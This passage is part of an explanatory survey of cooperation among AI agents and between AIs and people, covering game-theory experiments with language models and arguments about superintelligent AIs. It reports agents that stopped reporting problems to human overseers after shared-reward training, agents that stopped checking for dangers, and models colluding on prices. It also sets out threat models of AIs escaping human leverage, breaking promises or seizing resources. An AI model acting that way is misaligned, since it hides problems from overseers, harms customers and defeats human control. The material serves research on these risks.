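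These three models were no longer the strongest available when the results appeared in October 2026. They also differ so much that the behavior of one developer's model doesn't reliably predict that of another's, even when their average cooperation rates are nearly the same.

### People playing with an AI partner

People often cooperate less when they know that their partner is a machine. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) tested whether conversation changes this. In the experiment, 234 people played seven matches of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each with a δ of 0.8. Some played GPT-5.2 without talking, some could chat with it before each match, and some could do so before every round. A fourth group chatted with another person before every round.

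| Partner | Communication | Rounds in which people cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before each match | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 85% |
| Another person | Before every round | About 77% |

GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in at least nine out of ten matches, even when it couldn't chat. With these payoffs, trying to cooperate is worthwhile if the partner is at least 27% likely to reciprocate. People who played GPT-5.2 without chat therefore had good reason to cooperate more than they did. They lacked confidence in their partner, and one conversation was enough to provide it.

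The advantage of an AI partner over a human one was only marginally significant and no longer detectable in the last three matches. But people played differently with the two kinds of partner. When they could chat before every round, an estimated 40% used tit-for-tat with another person, and none did with GPT-5.2. An estimated 15% cooperated unconditionally with another person, and 40% did with GPT-5.2. These estimates are uncertain because a tit-for-tat player looks the same as an unconditional cooperator until someone defects.

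When cooperation between GPT-5.2 and a person broke down, the person had almost always defected first. GPT-5.2 then punished for longer than people did. People nearly always kept their promises to cooperate but carried out only about half of their threats to punish. An AI that understood this could exploit its partners, since many of them would not punish a defection, but GPT-5.2 rarely tried to.

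GPT-5.2's behaviour across these experiments fits strategic understanding better than a general habit of cooperating. It defected in single games when told to maximise its points, cooperated at first when there was an 80% chance of another round, and defected in the last round of a game with a known end. The prompts and partners differed between experiments, so this is not a controlled comparison. GPT-5.2 also fell short of a selfish player with a perfect grasp of strategy, who would have played the stag hunt better and tested whether people who always cooperated would tolerate an occasional defection.

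## AI agents sharing a resource, and the effect of selection and training on them

Two models that cooperate as a pair may still fail to cooperate in a group, where it is harder to retaliate against one defector and one player's restraint matters less. Groups of AI agents also change as users switch to the agents that earn them more and developers train new ones, so cooperation among today's models could grow or disappear.

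### Language models on the lake

The lake with five fishers comes from GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues built in 2024. Five copies of one language model fish for up to twelve months. Each month they choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and talk freely. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishing ends for good. Piatti and colleagues also wrote versions about a pasture and a polluted river that use the same arithmetic. They ran each version five times per model.

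GPT-4o kept the resource going for all twelve months in 53% of its runs, Claude 3 Opus in 47%, GPT-4 Turbo in 40%, Qwen-110B in 20% and GPT-4 in 7%. Most of the other models exhausted it within a month or two.

Poor arithmetic explains part of this. When Piatti and colleagues asked the models individually how much to harvest, each chose a sustainable amount at most about 30% of the time. Models that were better at calculating the sustainable limit also survived longer.

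Groups did much better when Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a stated amount. On average, these groups lasted four months longer and each agent collected 29 more units. A fisher who thinks only about its own catch may see no harm in taking 20 tons, but if all five do so, the lake is empty. However, the sentence also told the agents the sustainable limit, which many of them couldn't work out. The improvement may therefore owe more to the number than to the moral principle of considering what would happen if everyone did the same. Giving other agents only the number would have separated the two effects.

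Talking also helped, as the more successful models overused the resource by 22% more without it. Their agreements weren't binding, but all the agents could see the catches afterwards and respond. A greedy newcomer that hadn't taken part in the earlier discussions reduced GPT-4o's survival rate from 53% to 33%.

Agents that cannot talk may still coordinate by reasoning about their roles. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang et al., 2026) compared two prompts in GovSim without communication. The first told agents to predict each other's moves, and the second to work out a division of labour from their public roles and the task. The second raised the total catch from 207 to 400. Similar agents that predict each other can all adjust in the same direction, whereas a shared rule for dividing the work gives each agent a definite part.

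### When one agent has more power

Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, gave one of four agents an advantage. The agents share a pool of $120, and whatever remains in it doubles after each of twelve rounds, up to the original $120. In each round, an agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves. Ordinary agents can take up to $30. A boss has the same limit but moves last, after seeing what the others took. A king also moves last and can take everything that remains. In a final version, the king also announces the size of the pool and may lie about it.

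The table shows how often the pool lasted all twelve rounds, in five runs per model and version.

| Model | Equal power | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Five more models showed the same overall pattern, although Gemini 3.1 Flash always survived under a king.

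A king that takes everything early also reduces its own earnings. If all four players take $15 in each round, $60 remains and the king earns 5 + 15 = 20 per round, or 240 over the game. If the king takes the $75 that the others leave in the first round, it earns 25 and the game ends. Even a purely selfish king should therefore wait until the last round to take everything. GPT-4o and o3 did roughly this in the surviving runs that Borah plotted. GPT-4o-mini took 96% of what remained and ended every game in the first round.

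In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini had chosen a sustainable amount every time, and all six models in the table scored at least 92% when asked to choose between an immediate gain and a more profitable long-term plan. So the models could solve the problem when asked about it directly, but often didn't apply the answer when playing. This resembles the goal neglect that Proto and colleagues blamed for mistakes by human players.

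A leader's goals can matter even when the leader can't seize the resource. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), a leader guided the group's discussions, but each agent still chose its own harvest. Groups with a permanently prosocial leader always survived, and groups with a permanently competitive one always collapsed after one cycle. When agents elected leaders from a balanced mix of candidates, 90% of the groups survived.

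### Agents that write their own rules

Ostrom's successful communities made and changed their own rules. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) let the fishers in GovSim do the same. They could propose laws written as short computer programs, preview their effects and pass them by majority vote. A law could limit catches, impose fines, share out savings or expel a member. Rehm tested eight models from the Claude, GPT, Qwen and Mistral families. Each fisher now needed 7 tons of fish a month to avoid starving.

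When the lake could hold 100 tons, 75% of groups with self-government lasted twelve months without anyone starving, compared with 52.5% of groups without it. The difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, so it is only suggestive.

In the harshest version, the lake's capacity fell to 56 tons, so it could sustain a catch of 28 tons, enough for four fishers but not five. Only 2.5% of self-governing groups avoided starvation. The agents often proposed expelling someone. Across all versions, 17% of proposals had a preview naming the member who would be expelled, but only 1.6% of these passed.

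Votes on a law depended more on how it was presented than on what it did. Rehm put the same expulsion law to a vote in different forms. It won 8% of the votes when the preview named the victim, and 55% when the expulsion would happen later and the preview therefore showed no victim. Many voters approved the law even though they described the expulsion in their own words.

Extended reasoning and a starting treasury of 100 tons each raised the success rate in the harshest version to 27.5%. Agents with extended reasoning proposed and passed more expulsions. Those given the treasury mostly shared out the reserves and kept everyone. Letting one agent pass laws without a vote raised the rate to only 15%, which was not a significant improvement.

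### A shared energy reserve

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) removed both rules and conversation. Four copies of the same model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3) each managed an electricity user with its own battery and access to a common reserve. Each had to keep its own supply running throughout the game. The reserve refilled fastest when half full. Once empty, it refilled only if an agent contributed to it.

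All three models preserved the reserve when their combined demand did not exceed its maximum refill rate. When demand was 10% or 20% above that rate, they drew the reserve down. At 20%, 29 of 30 groups effectively emptied it within 24 rounds, although they could have reduced some of their consumption.

The models acted like impatient players, reducing their own later supply. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that selfish users would preserve the reserve if they valued the next round at 95% of the current one, but at 90% would deplete it about as badly as the models did. Selfishness alone therefore doesn't explain the depletion. More reasoning reduced Gemini's shortfall by more than three quarters but made no detectable difference to the other two models.

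### When users copy whatever earns more

None of these experiments let successful agents displace unsuccessful ones. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied what happens when they do. They were motivated by the prospect that many people may soon send AI assistants to use the same services. They mention web crawlers that took down some small code-hosting sites while competing to download training data.

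They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies under either collective instructions, such as "be altruistic", or selfish ones, such as "be opportunistic". The same model then turned each strategy into code. This produced 9,216 programs for three games of 20 rounds:

- In the public goods game, each contribution doubles and the whole group shares it equally.
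- In the collective risk game, everyone receives 2 units if at least half the group gives up 1 unit each, as when a town needs enough volunteers to prevent a flood.
- In the common pool game, players take a moderate or a large share of a resource that regrows.

Players saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round, not who they were, and could not communicate.

Collective instructions produced more cooperation in every case, but their effect varied. In the public goods game, GPT's selfish strategies did almost as badly as possible when they formed the majority, while Gemini's still did well because they were more likely to start by cooperating. In the common pool game, Gemini's strategies did well in groups of four, but in groups of 64 welfare was only halfway between the worst and best possible outcomes, even when all the strategies came from collective instructions.

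Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users, each with a chosen model and instruction. After every four games, each user compared their earnings with those of a random other user. If the other user had earned more, they were more likely to copy that user's model and type of instruction, but not the exact program. The table shows the outcome after about 2,000 generations. Welfare is 0% at the lowest total payoff the game allows and 100% at the highest.

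| | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare, groups of 4 | 65% | 57% | 91% |
| Welfare, groups of 64 | 4% | 23% | 15% |
| Users with collective instructions, groups of 4 | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| Users with collective instructions, groups of 64 | 11% | 9% | 19% |

The 23% is lower than the 24% welfare that a group of 64 would get in the collective risk game if nobody ever contributed, because contributions that fall short of the target are wasted and the large groups practically never reached it.

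Larger groups weaken the incentive to contribute, as in any public goods game with a fixed multiplier. Here, a player earns 0.5 more per round by free riding than by contributing in a group of four, and 0.97 more in a group of 64.

Strategies that retaliate against any defection also rarely sustain cooperation in a large group, because the group is likely to contain at least one defector. More tolerant strategies can sustain it, but a free rider then loses almost nothing, because one defection hardly changes the number of cooperators the others see.

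The makeup of small groups also varies more by chance. If half of all users give collective instructions, about one in sixteen groups of four consists entirely of such users, while a group of 64 almost never does. Willis and colleagues think that the high earnings of these all-collective groups kept collective instructions common. The results hardly changed when each user played 16 games per generation instead of four, which should even out lucky draws. This suggests that collective strategies in small groups did well on average.

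Despite the 91% in the common pool game, about 44% of users still gave selfish instructions, nearly all of them to Gemini, whose selfish strategies preserve the resource in small groups.

These simulations show a risk, but they can't predict what real users will do, because the models were small and ran with little reasoning, the programs could not be revised during a game, and real users care about more than earnings. Making imitation stronger or weaker changed the exact numbers, but larger groups were still more likely to end badly.

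### Why selection sometimes raises cooperation

In the CoopEval experiments of Tewolde and colleagues, selection made cooperation almost universal when the games were repeated or the agents could use mediators or contracts, but nearly eliminated it without these mechanisms. This is because selection spreads whatever earns more, and the mechanisms can make cooperating earn more than defecting.

The games in Willis and colleagues' study were also repeated, but in a large anonymous group, repetition gives players little power to reward or punish specific individuals. Tewolde and colleagues tested their mechanisms on groups of two or three, and nobody has shown that the mechanisms would work equally well among 64 players, though a contract looks promising in theory. In the public goods game, a player in a group of 64 loses 0.97 by contributing, so a payment of just over 0.015 from each of the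 other 63 would make contributing worthwhile. The difficulty would be getting all 64 to sign and enforcing the payments.

Reputation can also make cooperation advantageous. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had language models play a donor game over several generations. Each agent starts with 10 units, and donors can give some to a recipient, who receives twice that amount. Donors know something about the recipient's past behavior. After each generation, the half that earned more survives, and new agents receive strategies from earlier ones.

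This design allows indirect reciprocity to spread, but it also gives agents a reason to be stingy. Only the top half survive, and each unit a donor gives away adds two units to a competitor's total. Selection on rank therefore works against generosity more strongly than selection on total earnings would, especially in a small population.

### Learning to shape the other player's learning

Training, like selection, favours behaviour that brings higher payoffs, but it changes an agent's strategy rather than its share of the population. Suppose Rose and Bill are programs that learn in this way. In a standard prisoner's dilemma played once, defecting gives each of them a higher payoff whatever the other does, so every adjustment makes defection more likely.

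Repeating the game makes a better outcome possible, but learners may not find it. An independent learner treats the other player as a fixed part of its surroundings. If Bill's strategy doesn't yet respond to Rose's moves, she still earns 1 more per round by defecting, and the same is true for Bill if her strategy doesn't respond to his.

Foerster and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed that each learner should anticipate how its behaviour will change what the other learns. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that determine Rose's and Bill's strategies, and let V₁ be Rose's payoff. An independent learner changes θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A learning-aware one increases

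V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the adjustment Bill is about to make to raise his own payoff. Because Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, Rose can influence it.

To see how this leads to reciprocity, suppose Rose cooperates with probability p after Bill cooperates and with probability q after he defects. In a long game, cooperating lowers Bill's payoff by 1 now and raises his expected payoff in the next round by 2(p − q). If p exceeds q by more than one half, his learning moves him towards cooperation, which benefits Rose. If she is learning-aware, she therefore has a selfish reason to reward cooperation and punish defection. Foerster and colleagues found that two learning-aware agents learned tit-for-tat, while independent learners did not. *LOQA* (2024) reports a similar result with a different learning method.

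Kasberger and colleagues found that independent Q-learning algorithms learned to cooperate in some repeated games without anticipating how other players would learn. Whether independent learners cooperate depends on the algorithm, what it remembers and how strongly the game rewards cooperation.

Learning awareness also requires knowledge that a real opponent may not provide. According to *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024), methods like Foerster's had worked only with full access to the other player's internal settings or learning signals, and did much worse when they had to estimate these. Later methods need less of this access. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) uses one that handles more than two agents and builds reciprocity into the training signal. The method gives an agent extra credit for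 helping others when its own results have been better than expected, and for hurting them when its results have been worse.

An agent that can shape how others learn can use that ability to exploit them. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) points out that a single learning-aware player among ordinary learners can treat their learning as part of a standard maximisation problem. Such a player could aim for an extortionate share, since opponents who only adjust towards higher payoffs give in to extortion.

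### A model trained on shared rewards

A developer could instead reward agents for the group's success. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to work as an organisation in which a chief executive hires up to eight specialists. All of them run on the same model, and each gets the same credit in training for the organisation's result. The researchers then tested successive versions of the model in social dilemmas it had not been trained on.

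In a public goods game without punishment, average contributions were 49% at training step 50, 81% at step 100, 31% at step 150 and 51% at step 200. When players could punish each other, contributions stayed between 94% and 97%. Training on shared rewards therefore didn't produce lasting high contributions without punishment.

Trust declined more steadily. In a stag hunt that needed six of the eight players to choose the stag, the share who did so fell from 98% to 56%. The agents didn't mention self-interest more often in their reasoning, but they wrote more about the safety of the guaranteed payoff. In a shared fishery, they kept close to the sustainable quota at every stage. The share of tokens they spent on harming a rival team fell from 56% to about 10%, but they never gave more than 1% to a pool that benefited both teams.

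Loyalty within the organisation may also have worked against people outside it. The agents almost always refused to take part in harmful actions, but in two of three scenarios they largely stopped reporting problems to human overseers. In one of these, where other agents urged them to join a cyberattack, the share of runs in which someone alerted the responsible team fell from 77% at step 50 to zero by step 186. In the third scenario, about an unsafe product, reporting fell and then mostly recovered. Zarov and colleagues suggest that training never rewarded reports to outsiders. They had no comparison model trained on individual rewards, so the shared reward may not have caused any of these changes.

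Rewarding a group's success can also improve its score without making its members more helpful. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, studied a game in which an agent can pay to discover a hidden danger in a teammate's task and warn the teammate. An automatic method rewrote the agents' prompts to increase the score. With Muse Spark 1.1, team success rose from 22% to 100%, but the agents almost stopped checking for dangers because they had learned that the most attractive option was always the dangerous one. Breaking this pattern reduced success to 12.5%, and reversing it reduced success to zero.

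### When cooperation harms outsiders

Pricing algorithms can cooperate at their customers' expense by keeping prices high and responding to any price cut with low prices. An algorithm that learns only from profits can learn to do this by trial and error, without communicating or being told to collude. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite experiments in which language models, without explicit instructions, coordinated on collusive outcomes or divided markets. Calvano and colleagues raised the same concern about simpler pricing algorithms in 2020.

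Suppose two firms play the standard game with profits as the payoffs, and cooperating means keeping prices high. In each round in which both cooperate, their combined profits rise from 2 to 4 but customers lose 3, so firms and customers together are worse off by 1. Longer horizons, better memory and readable code would all make this cooperation more reliable, so a competition authority would have reason to restrict the same mechanisms that help the fishers preserve their lake.

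## Would more rational AI cooperate more reliably than people?

People fail to cooperate partly because they lose track of their plans, forget what others did and misjudge whom to trust. AIs far more capable than today's might rarely make such mistakes. They might also be able to inspect and punish each other, while people might not be able to inspect or punish them, so AIs could cooperate well with each other but badly with people.

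### What could help AIs cooperate with each other

Repeated play rewards cooperation only if players care enough about later rounds. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) expects an AI to be far more patient than a person because an AI with backup copies has no natural lifespan. Accurate memory would also make a bad reputation harder to escape, although longer records made some of today's models less cooperative. Copies of one model might cooperate even in a single game if they reason functionally, and programs that read each other's code can sometimes prove that both will cooperate. AI governance researcher Allan Dafoe coined the term "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" for the idea that sufficiently advanced AIs will be extremely good at cooperating with each other. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broadly human abilities.

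The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed that AIs could go further and merge their goals. He assumed that each AI has a utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how much the AI values it. Two AIs could combine their functions into a compromise, build a successor that pursues it and hand over their resources, so that neither would have to trust the other's promises.

Suppose Rose and Bill are AIs facing the standard game, and they can merge into a successor that gives weight w to Rose's payoff and 1 − w to Bill's. The successor values mutual cooperation at 2, a lone defection by Rose at 3w and a lone defection by Bill at 3(1 − w), so it chooses mutual cooperation if w is between one third and two thirds. If w were 0.7, it would prefer Rose to defect alone, which gives her 3 and Bill nothing. Bill would refuse these terms because he gets 1 without a merger.

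Giving two AIs' goals equal weight in a shared successor can still produce a lopsided result. Suppose one AI wants red paperclips, the other wants blue ones, and the successor maximises the total number of paperclips. If red paperclips take 1% fewer resources to make, it will make only red ones. To get blue ones, the other AI would have to demand a fixed share of the resources instead of equal weight.

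In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that two superintelligences, AIs far more capable than any person, could jointly supervise the construction of a third and then transfer power to it in small steps. Transferring all their power at once would be risky.

Critics doubt that AIs will have goals in a form they can merge. Paulson, writing on LessWrong, finds it increasingly plausible that AIs will have no explicit utility functions. Merging two AIs may then be no easier than merging two people. Paulson also compares reading another AI's code to looking at a person's brain scan, which reveals little about the person's intentions without much better tools. The AI researcher Richard Ngo adds that an AI could behave as if it had a utility function but encode it in a neural network where it is hard to isolate.

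Ngo also points out that people have bodies, which makes it hard for them to hide from the government. A program that can copy itself anywhere might break an agreement and disappear. In the standard game, reputation stops sustaining cooperation if defectors can escape their records more than half the time.

Dai replied that AIs wouldn't need to write their goals down to merge. If two AIs could each isolate the part of their network that evaluates outcomes, a successor could maximise a weighted average of the two parts' outputs. AIs whose goals were too entangled for this would lose ground to those that could merge. He also argued that AI developers can explore many more kinds of minds than evolution did, and that some should be much better at coordinating than people are.

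This argument makes it plausible that AIs will eventually coordinate better than people, but it doesn't show how soon. Greater intelligence improves both lying and lie detection, and nobody knows which will improve faster. Even near-copies might not act together. When another forum user imagined billions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann running on servers, Paulson expected most of them to side with the people they worked for.

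### Why rational agents may still fight

War between rational agents is puzzling because it destroys things they could have divided. Suppose A and B dispute 100 units, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. If both know that each has a 50% chance of winning, each expects 40 from a fight, so both prefer an even split, which gives them 50 each.

Now suppose A's chance of winning is either 0.5 or 0.8. Only A knows which, and B considers the two equally likely. B makes a single offer, and A either accepts it or fights. A expects 40 from a fight if its chance is 0.5, and 70 if its chance is 0.8.

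| B's offer to A | If A's chance is 0.5 | If A's chance is 0.8 | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A accepts and B keeps 60 | A fights and B expects 10 | 35 |
| 70 | A accepts and B keeps 30 | A accepts and B keeps 30 | 30 |

B does better by offering 40, so they fight half the time. Neither has made a mistake, and greater intelligence alone would not change B's offer. When they fight, A expects 70 and B expects 10, so both would have preferred a split that gave A 75 and B 25. But A can't get that split by announcing that it is strong, because a weak A would say the same.

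The result depends on the numbers. B would make the larger offer if it thought A was more than 60% likely to be strong, or if fighting cost each of them more than 15.

Proof of A's strength would prevent the fight, but it might also help B prepare. If B's preparation reduced A's chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.7, A could expect only 60 from a fight and would have a weaker bargaining position. DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, study agents that can disclose information conditionally. A could then reveal its strength only if B had committed not to exploit the information.

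Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, call a conflict costly if all the agents involved would have preferred some other outcome. Private information is one cause of conflict they discuss. The same dispute over 100 units can illustrate the others:

- **Commitment problems.** Suppose both know that A's chance of winning is 0.8. A lottery with the same odds would spare them the cost of fighting. But if A lost the lottery, it could still expect 70 from a fight, so it would fight anyway. Unless something binds A to the result, B keeps the units only by winning twice, which has a 4% chance.
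- **Miscoordination.** Both might irrevocably commit to taking 60 units before learning of the other's commitment. Being able to commit faster could make this more likely.
- **A preference for conflict.** In an even fight, two agents would both rather fight than split the units equally if each cared more about a unit the other lost than about a unit of its own. Training that rewards agents for finishing ahead of others could encourage such spite.

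The political scientist James Fearon traced war between rational states mainly to private information and commitment problems. AIs that could reveal information and make credible commitments would avoid many of these conflicts. But those abilities would not be enough to help agents that coordinate badly or want to hurt each other.

Superintelligences would have good reason to look for a way around all of these problems, because fighting wastes resources that both sides could use. Some people expect them to find one, but Clifton and colleagues warn that AIs may become able to fight catastrophic wars before they can reliably avoid them. Early competition could make it risky to adopt the technology needed for cooperation, and some kinds of verification may be too hard to compute.

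Giving each AI the right goals would not necessarily prevent war either. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) considers AIs that try to do what their overseers want but still get into conflicts that none of the overseers would endorse. For example, an AI might misjudge how much its overseers would concede to keep the peace. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (2021), Torges argues that developers can't safely leave this problem to the AIs and are better placed to coordinate a solution themselves.

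### When one side no longer needs the other

Grim trigger can keep a stronger party cooperating only if that party would be worse off after cooperation ended. Suppose Rose is an AI that becomes less dependent on Bill over time, so that P, her payoff per round once cooperation has ended, rises from 1 towards 2. With the other standard payoffs unchanged, she should keep cooperating if δ is at least 1/(3 − P). When P is 1.5, δ must be at least 0.67, and when P is 1.8, it must be at least 0.83. Once P reaches 2, Rose does as well alone as she does with Bill, and no δ below 1 can sustain cooperation. If P rises above 2, patience gives Rose more reason to defect, because she cares more about the later rounds in which she would be better off without him.

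Expecting such a shift can cause a war before the shift happens. Suppose people and an AI dispute the 100 units, and the AI's chance of winning is 0.5 this year but will be 0.8 next year. People can expect 40 from fighting now. If they wait, the AI can expect 70 from fighting next year, so it will leave them at most 30. Both sides would prefer a lasting agreement that gives people 45, but the AI can't bind itself to keep it once it is stronger. People who care only about their share therefore do better by fighting now.

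Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that commitment problems of this kind are especially likely between people and AGI, because AI capabilities may grow quickly and unevenly. He also expects information failures, since people struggle to measure what AIs can do or understand how they work. An AI could ease the commitment problem by giving people lasting leverage, such as control over its power supply, but this would work only as long as the AI couldn't get around it.

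People might also be safe if AIs needed the same laws to deal with each other. The economist Robin Hanson compared this to choosing a country to retire in, where the most important thing is whether the inhabitants respect your property. Stealing from people could weaken laws that protect the AIs too. Dai replied that AIs able to merge would not need laws among themselves. Hanson's argument is stronger if merging is as hard as Paulson and Ngo suggest. But powerful groups can keep agreements with each other while ignoring everyone else, as European states did when they divided up Africa.

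Dai saw a further problem for people who want to keep AIs under control. An AI that lets people shut it down may be unable to merge with one that doesn't. Controllable AIs could therefore lose out to AIs that coordinate more freely.

### Would a powerful AI keep its promises?

Suppose people could still shut down a young AI that doesn't care about them. They might offer to let it become a superintelligence if it promised them a large share of the universe's resources. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people shouldn't make this deal, because the AI wouldn't keep its word.

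Their first reason is that the AI probably wouldn't value promises for their own sake. People evolved feelings of honour because a good reputation was useful in small groups whose members dealt with each other repeatedly. Natural selection could more easily produce a general dislike of cheating than a precise sense of when cheating is beneficial. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training an AI would produce the same feelings. Their second reason is that a superintelligence would have nothing to fear from people whose help it no longer needed.

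An AI that foresaw this problem might want to bind itself in advance. People would then have to distinguish an AI that had done so from one that was lying or mistaken about its future self. Suppose people would release an AI that would keep the promise with probability a, and release one that would break it with probability b. If keeping the promise means giving up half the universe, the AI that would keep it expects a/2 of the universe and the one that would break it expects b. Being trustworthy is worthwhile only if a is more than twice b. A capable liar can offer the same assurances as an honest AI, so the two probabilities may be almost equal.

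Yudkowsky and Soares compare such an AI to a used-car salesman who is honest only with customers who can tell whether a car works. They think two superintelligences could make binding deals because each could understand the other's mind. If people could understand an AI that well, they could probably build one that wanted to help them, so they wouldn't need its promise.

A smaller request would require less insight. If people asked for only 1% of the universe, a would only need to exceed b by slightly more than 1%. They could also limit themselves to deals that both sides complete while people still have some power. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs may keep their promises, especially if developers have trained them to talk like honourable people. But they expect this honesty to fail in a superintelligence, which they compare to an adult who doesn't feel bound by promises made at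 age four.

The claim that an AI won't value promises is a prediction about training and could be wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated with generous partners in the last round of a game, though it would have done better by defecting. This suggests that training can produce an AI that doesn't act purely on calculation. No one has been able to observe whether an AI would still cooperate this way if it no longer depended on anyone.

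### Self-interested restraint

Thompson argues that even a superintelligence that doesn't care about people might not take everything they have. If people can credibly punish theft, the AI will trade with them. If they can't punish it but can move their production to a rival AI's territory, it will steal less to keep them from leaving. If they can't leave either, it may still tax them rather than rob them, because robbery would destroy their reason to produce anything.

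On the lake, the five fishers catch 50 tons a month. Suppose an AI can take 30 tons each month and leave them enough to continue. Or it can seize all 50 tons now, after which they catch only 10 tons a month, which it also seizes. Taxing them is better for the AI if

30/(1 − δ) ≥ 50 + 10δ/(1 − δ),

which means δ must be at least one half. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough to meet such conditions.

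In his bleakest case, an AI has only one chance to take anything. People can respond by producing just enough to live on, so there is little to steal. If the AI wants more, it has to pay in advance. Suppose buying fish is worth 20 to it and spending its effort elsewhere is worth 15. It will pay now for fish next month if it values later delivery at 75% or more of immediate delivery. But the model ends with the delivery, so it doesn't cover whether the AI might then take back its payment.

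Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires an AI that people can neither punish nor escape and that cares little about the future. But his argument assumes the AI wants what people produce. He defends this by saying that a superintelligence might leave ordinary work to people and do harder tasks itself.

That doesn't guarantee people would be worth the resources they use. If the AI could replace the fishers with machines that brought it 45 tons a month after costs, it would gain more from the lake without them. With 45 in place of 10, the inequality would require a δ of 4, which is impossible. Thompson suggests people might bribe an AI that was merely indifferent to them, but they would need something it couldn't simply take.

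Restraint can also fall far short of good treatment. Thompson notes that his argument applies to slavery, where a patient AI would provide food and healthcare to keep its workers productive.

Hutchins (2024), in *Morality as Cooperation Part II*, thinks self-interest could lead agents to adopt a moral code. The essay builds on the theory of Curry and colleagues that moral rules solve recurring problems of cooperation. Hutchins imagines selfish agents that have different goals but all benefit from trade and from not being attacked. To secure these benefits, they negotiate a code that limits what each may do but lets each pursue its own goals.

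An agent can test a proposed rule by asking what would happen if everyone were allowed to follow it. For example, a paperclip maximizer might want a rule that allows it to kill its rivals, but the same rule would allow them to kill it. If it acted on that rule, other agents would have reason to unite against it. If the maximizer foresaw this, it would accept limits on how it makes paperclips.

This works only if the others are strong enough to be a threat. In *Morality as Cooperation Part III*, Hutchins recognises that AIs might become too powerful for people to restrain, stop needing people economically, or form a group of their own. Asking "what would happen if everyone did this?" protects only those who are included in "everyone". Hutchins wants that group to be as large as practical, but admits having no argument from first principles that it should include people. Human morality has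 the same gap, since most people give wild animals little or no place in their moral codes.

Hutchins proposes simulations in which moral codes evolve to make groups successful while individual agents learn to exploit weaknesses in those codes. A hard test would be whether the codes that evolve protect even members who can neither help nor threaten the others.

### Training against a fixed world

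A game with a cooperative equilibrium usually has worse equilibria too. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that current training doesn't prepare AIs to help societies reach the better ones. They call this approach solipsistic because developers train AIs on fixed text and test them on fixed problems, whereas people, institutions and other AIs respond to what an AI does once it is in use.

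Suppose a developer trains an agent to play the standard prisoner's dilemma against records of players who always cooperated. The recorded moves stay the same whatever the agent does, so it learns to defect and gets 3 per round. When two such agents play each other, both defect and each gets 1. Making them better at the training task would only make them defect more reliably.

Trivedi and colleagues call this kind of optimisation self-undermining, because the more aggressively an AI exploits a pattern in other people's behaviour, the sooner they change it. In one imagined example, competing AI systems make false restaurant reservations to offer their users more tables. The restaurants respond by overbooking, and eventually fully booked restaurants have empty tables.

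Trivedi and colleagues argue that even a more capable AI may not be able to predict these responses, because a new AI creates situations without precedent, people change their behaviour when they know someone is predicting it, and there are too many combinations of responses to model. They add that even an AI with perfect predictions shouldn't impose an outcome on people, since institutions depend on people accepting how those institutions make decisions.

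These are good reasons to doubt that an AI could plan for a whole society, but an agent can cooperate without predicting so much. An agent playing tit-for-tat needs to know only the other player's last move, and current models have proposed contracts that made cooperation the best choice for everyone. Developers can also train agents alongside others that adapt, and Trivedi and colleagues themselves recommend testing AIs this way. Their argument is therefore more convincing as a criticism of a training method than as a prediction about every superintelligence that method might produce.

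Their argument is stronger when they reject the idea that competition will eliminate uncooperative AIs. Selection favours cooperation under particular conditions, such as repeated dealings between partners who can recognise each other, but AI agents often deal with each other anonymously or through intermediaries. In simulations by Willis and colleagues, large anonymous groups usually ended up with little cooperation.

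Experiments with today's models can't settle how much more capable AIs would behave. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* cautions that models respond to irrelevant changes in wording, have probably read about the prisoner's dilemma in training and may recognise when someone is testing them. It also says that current models are not very strategic, though this is less true of the newer models that defected in single games and cooperated once contracts made it worthwhile.

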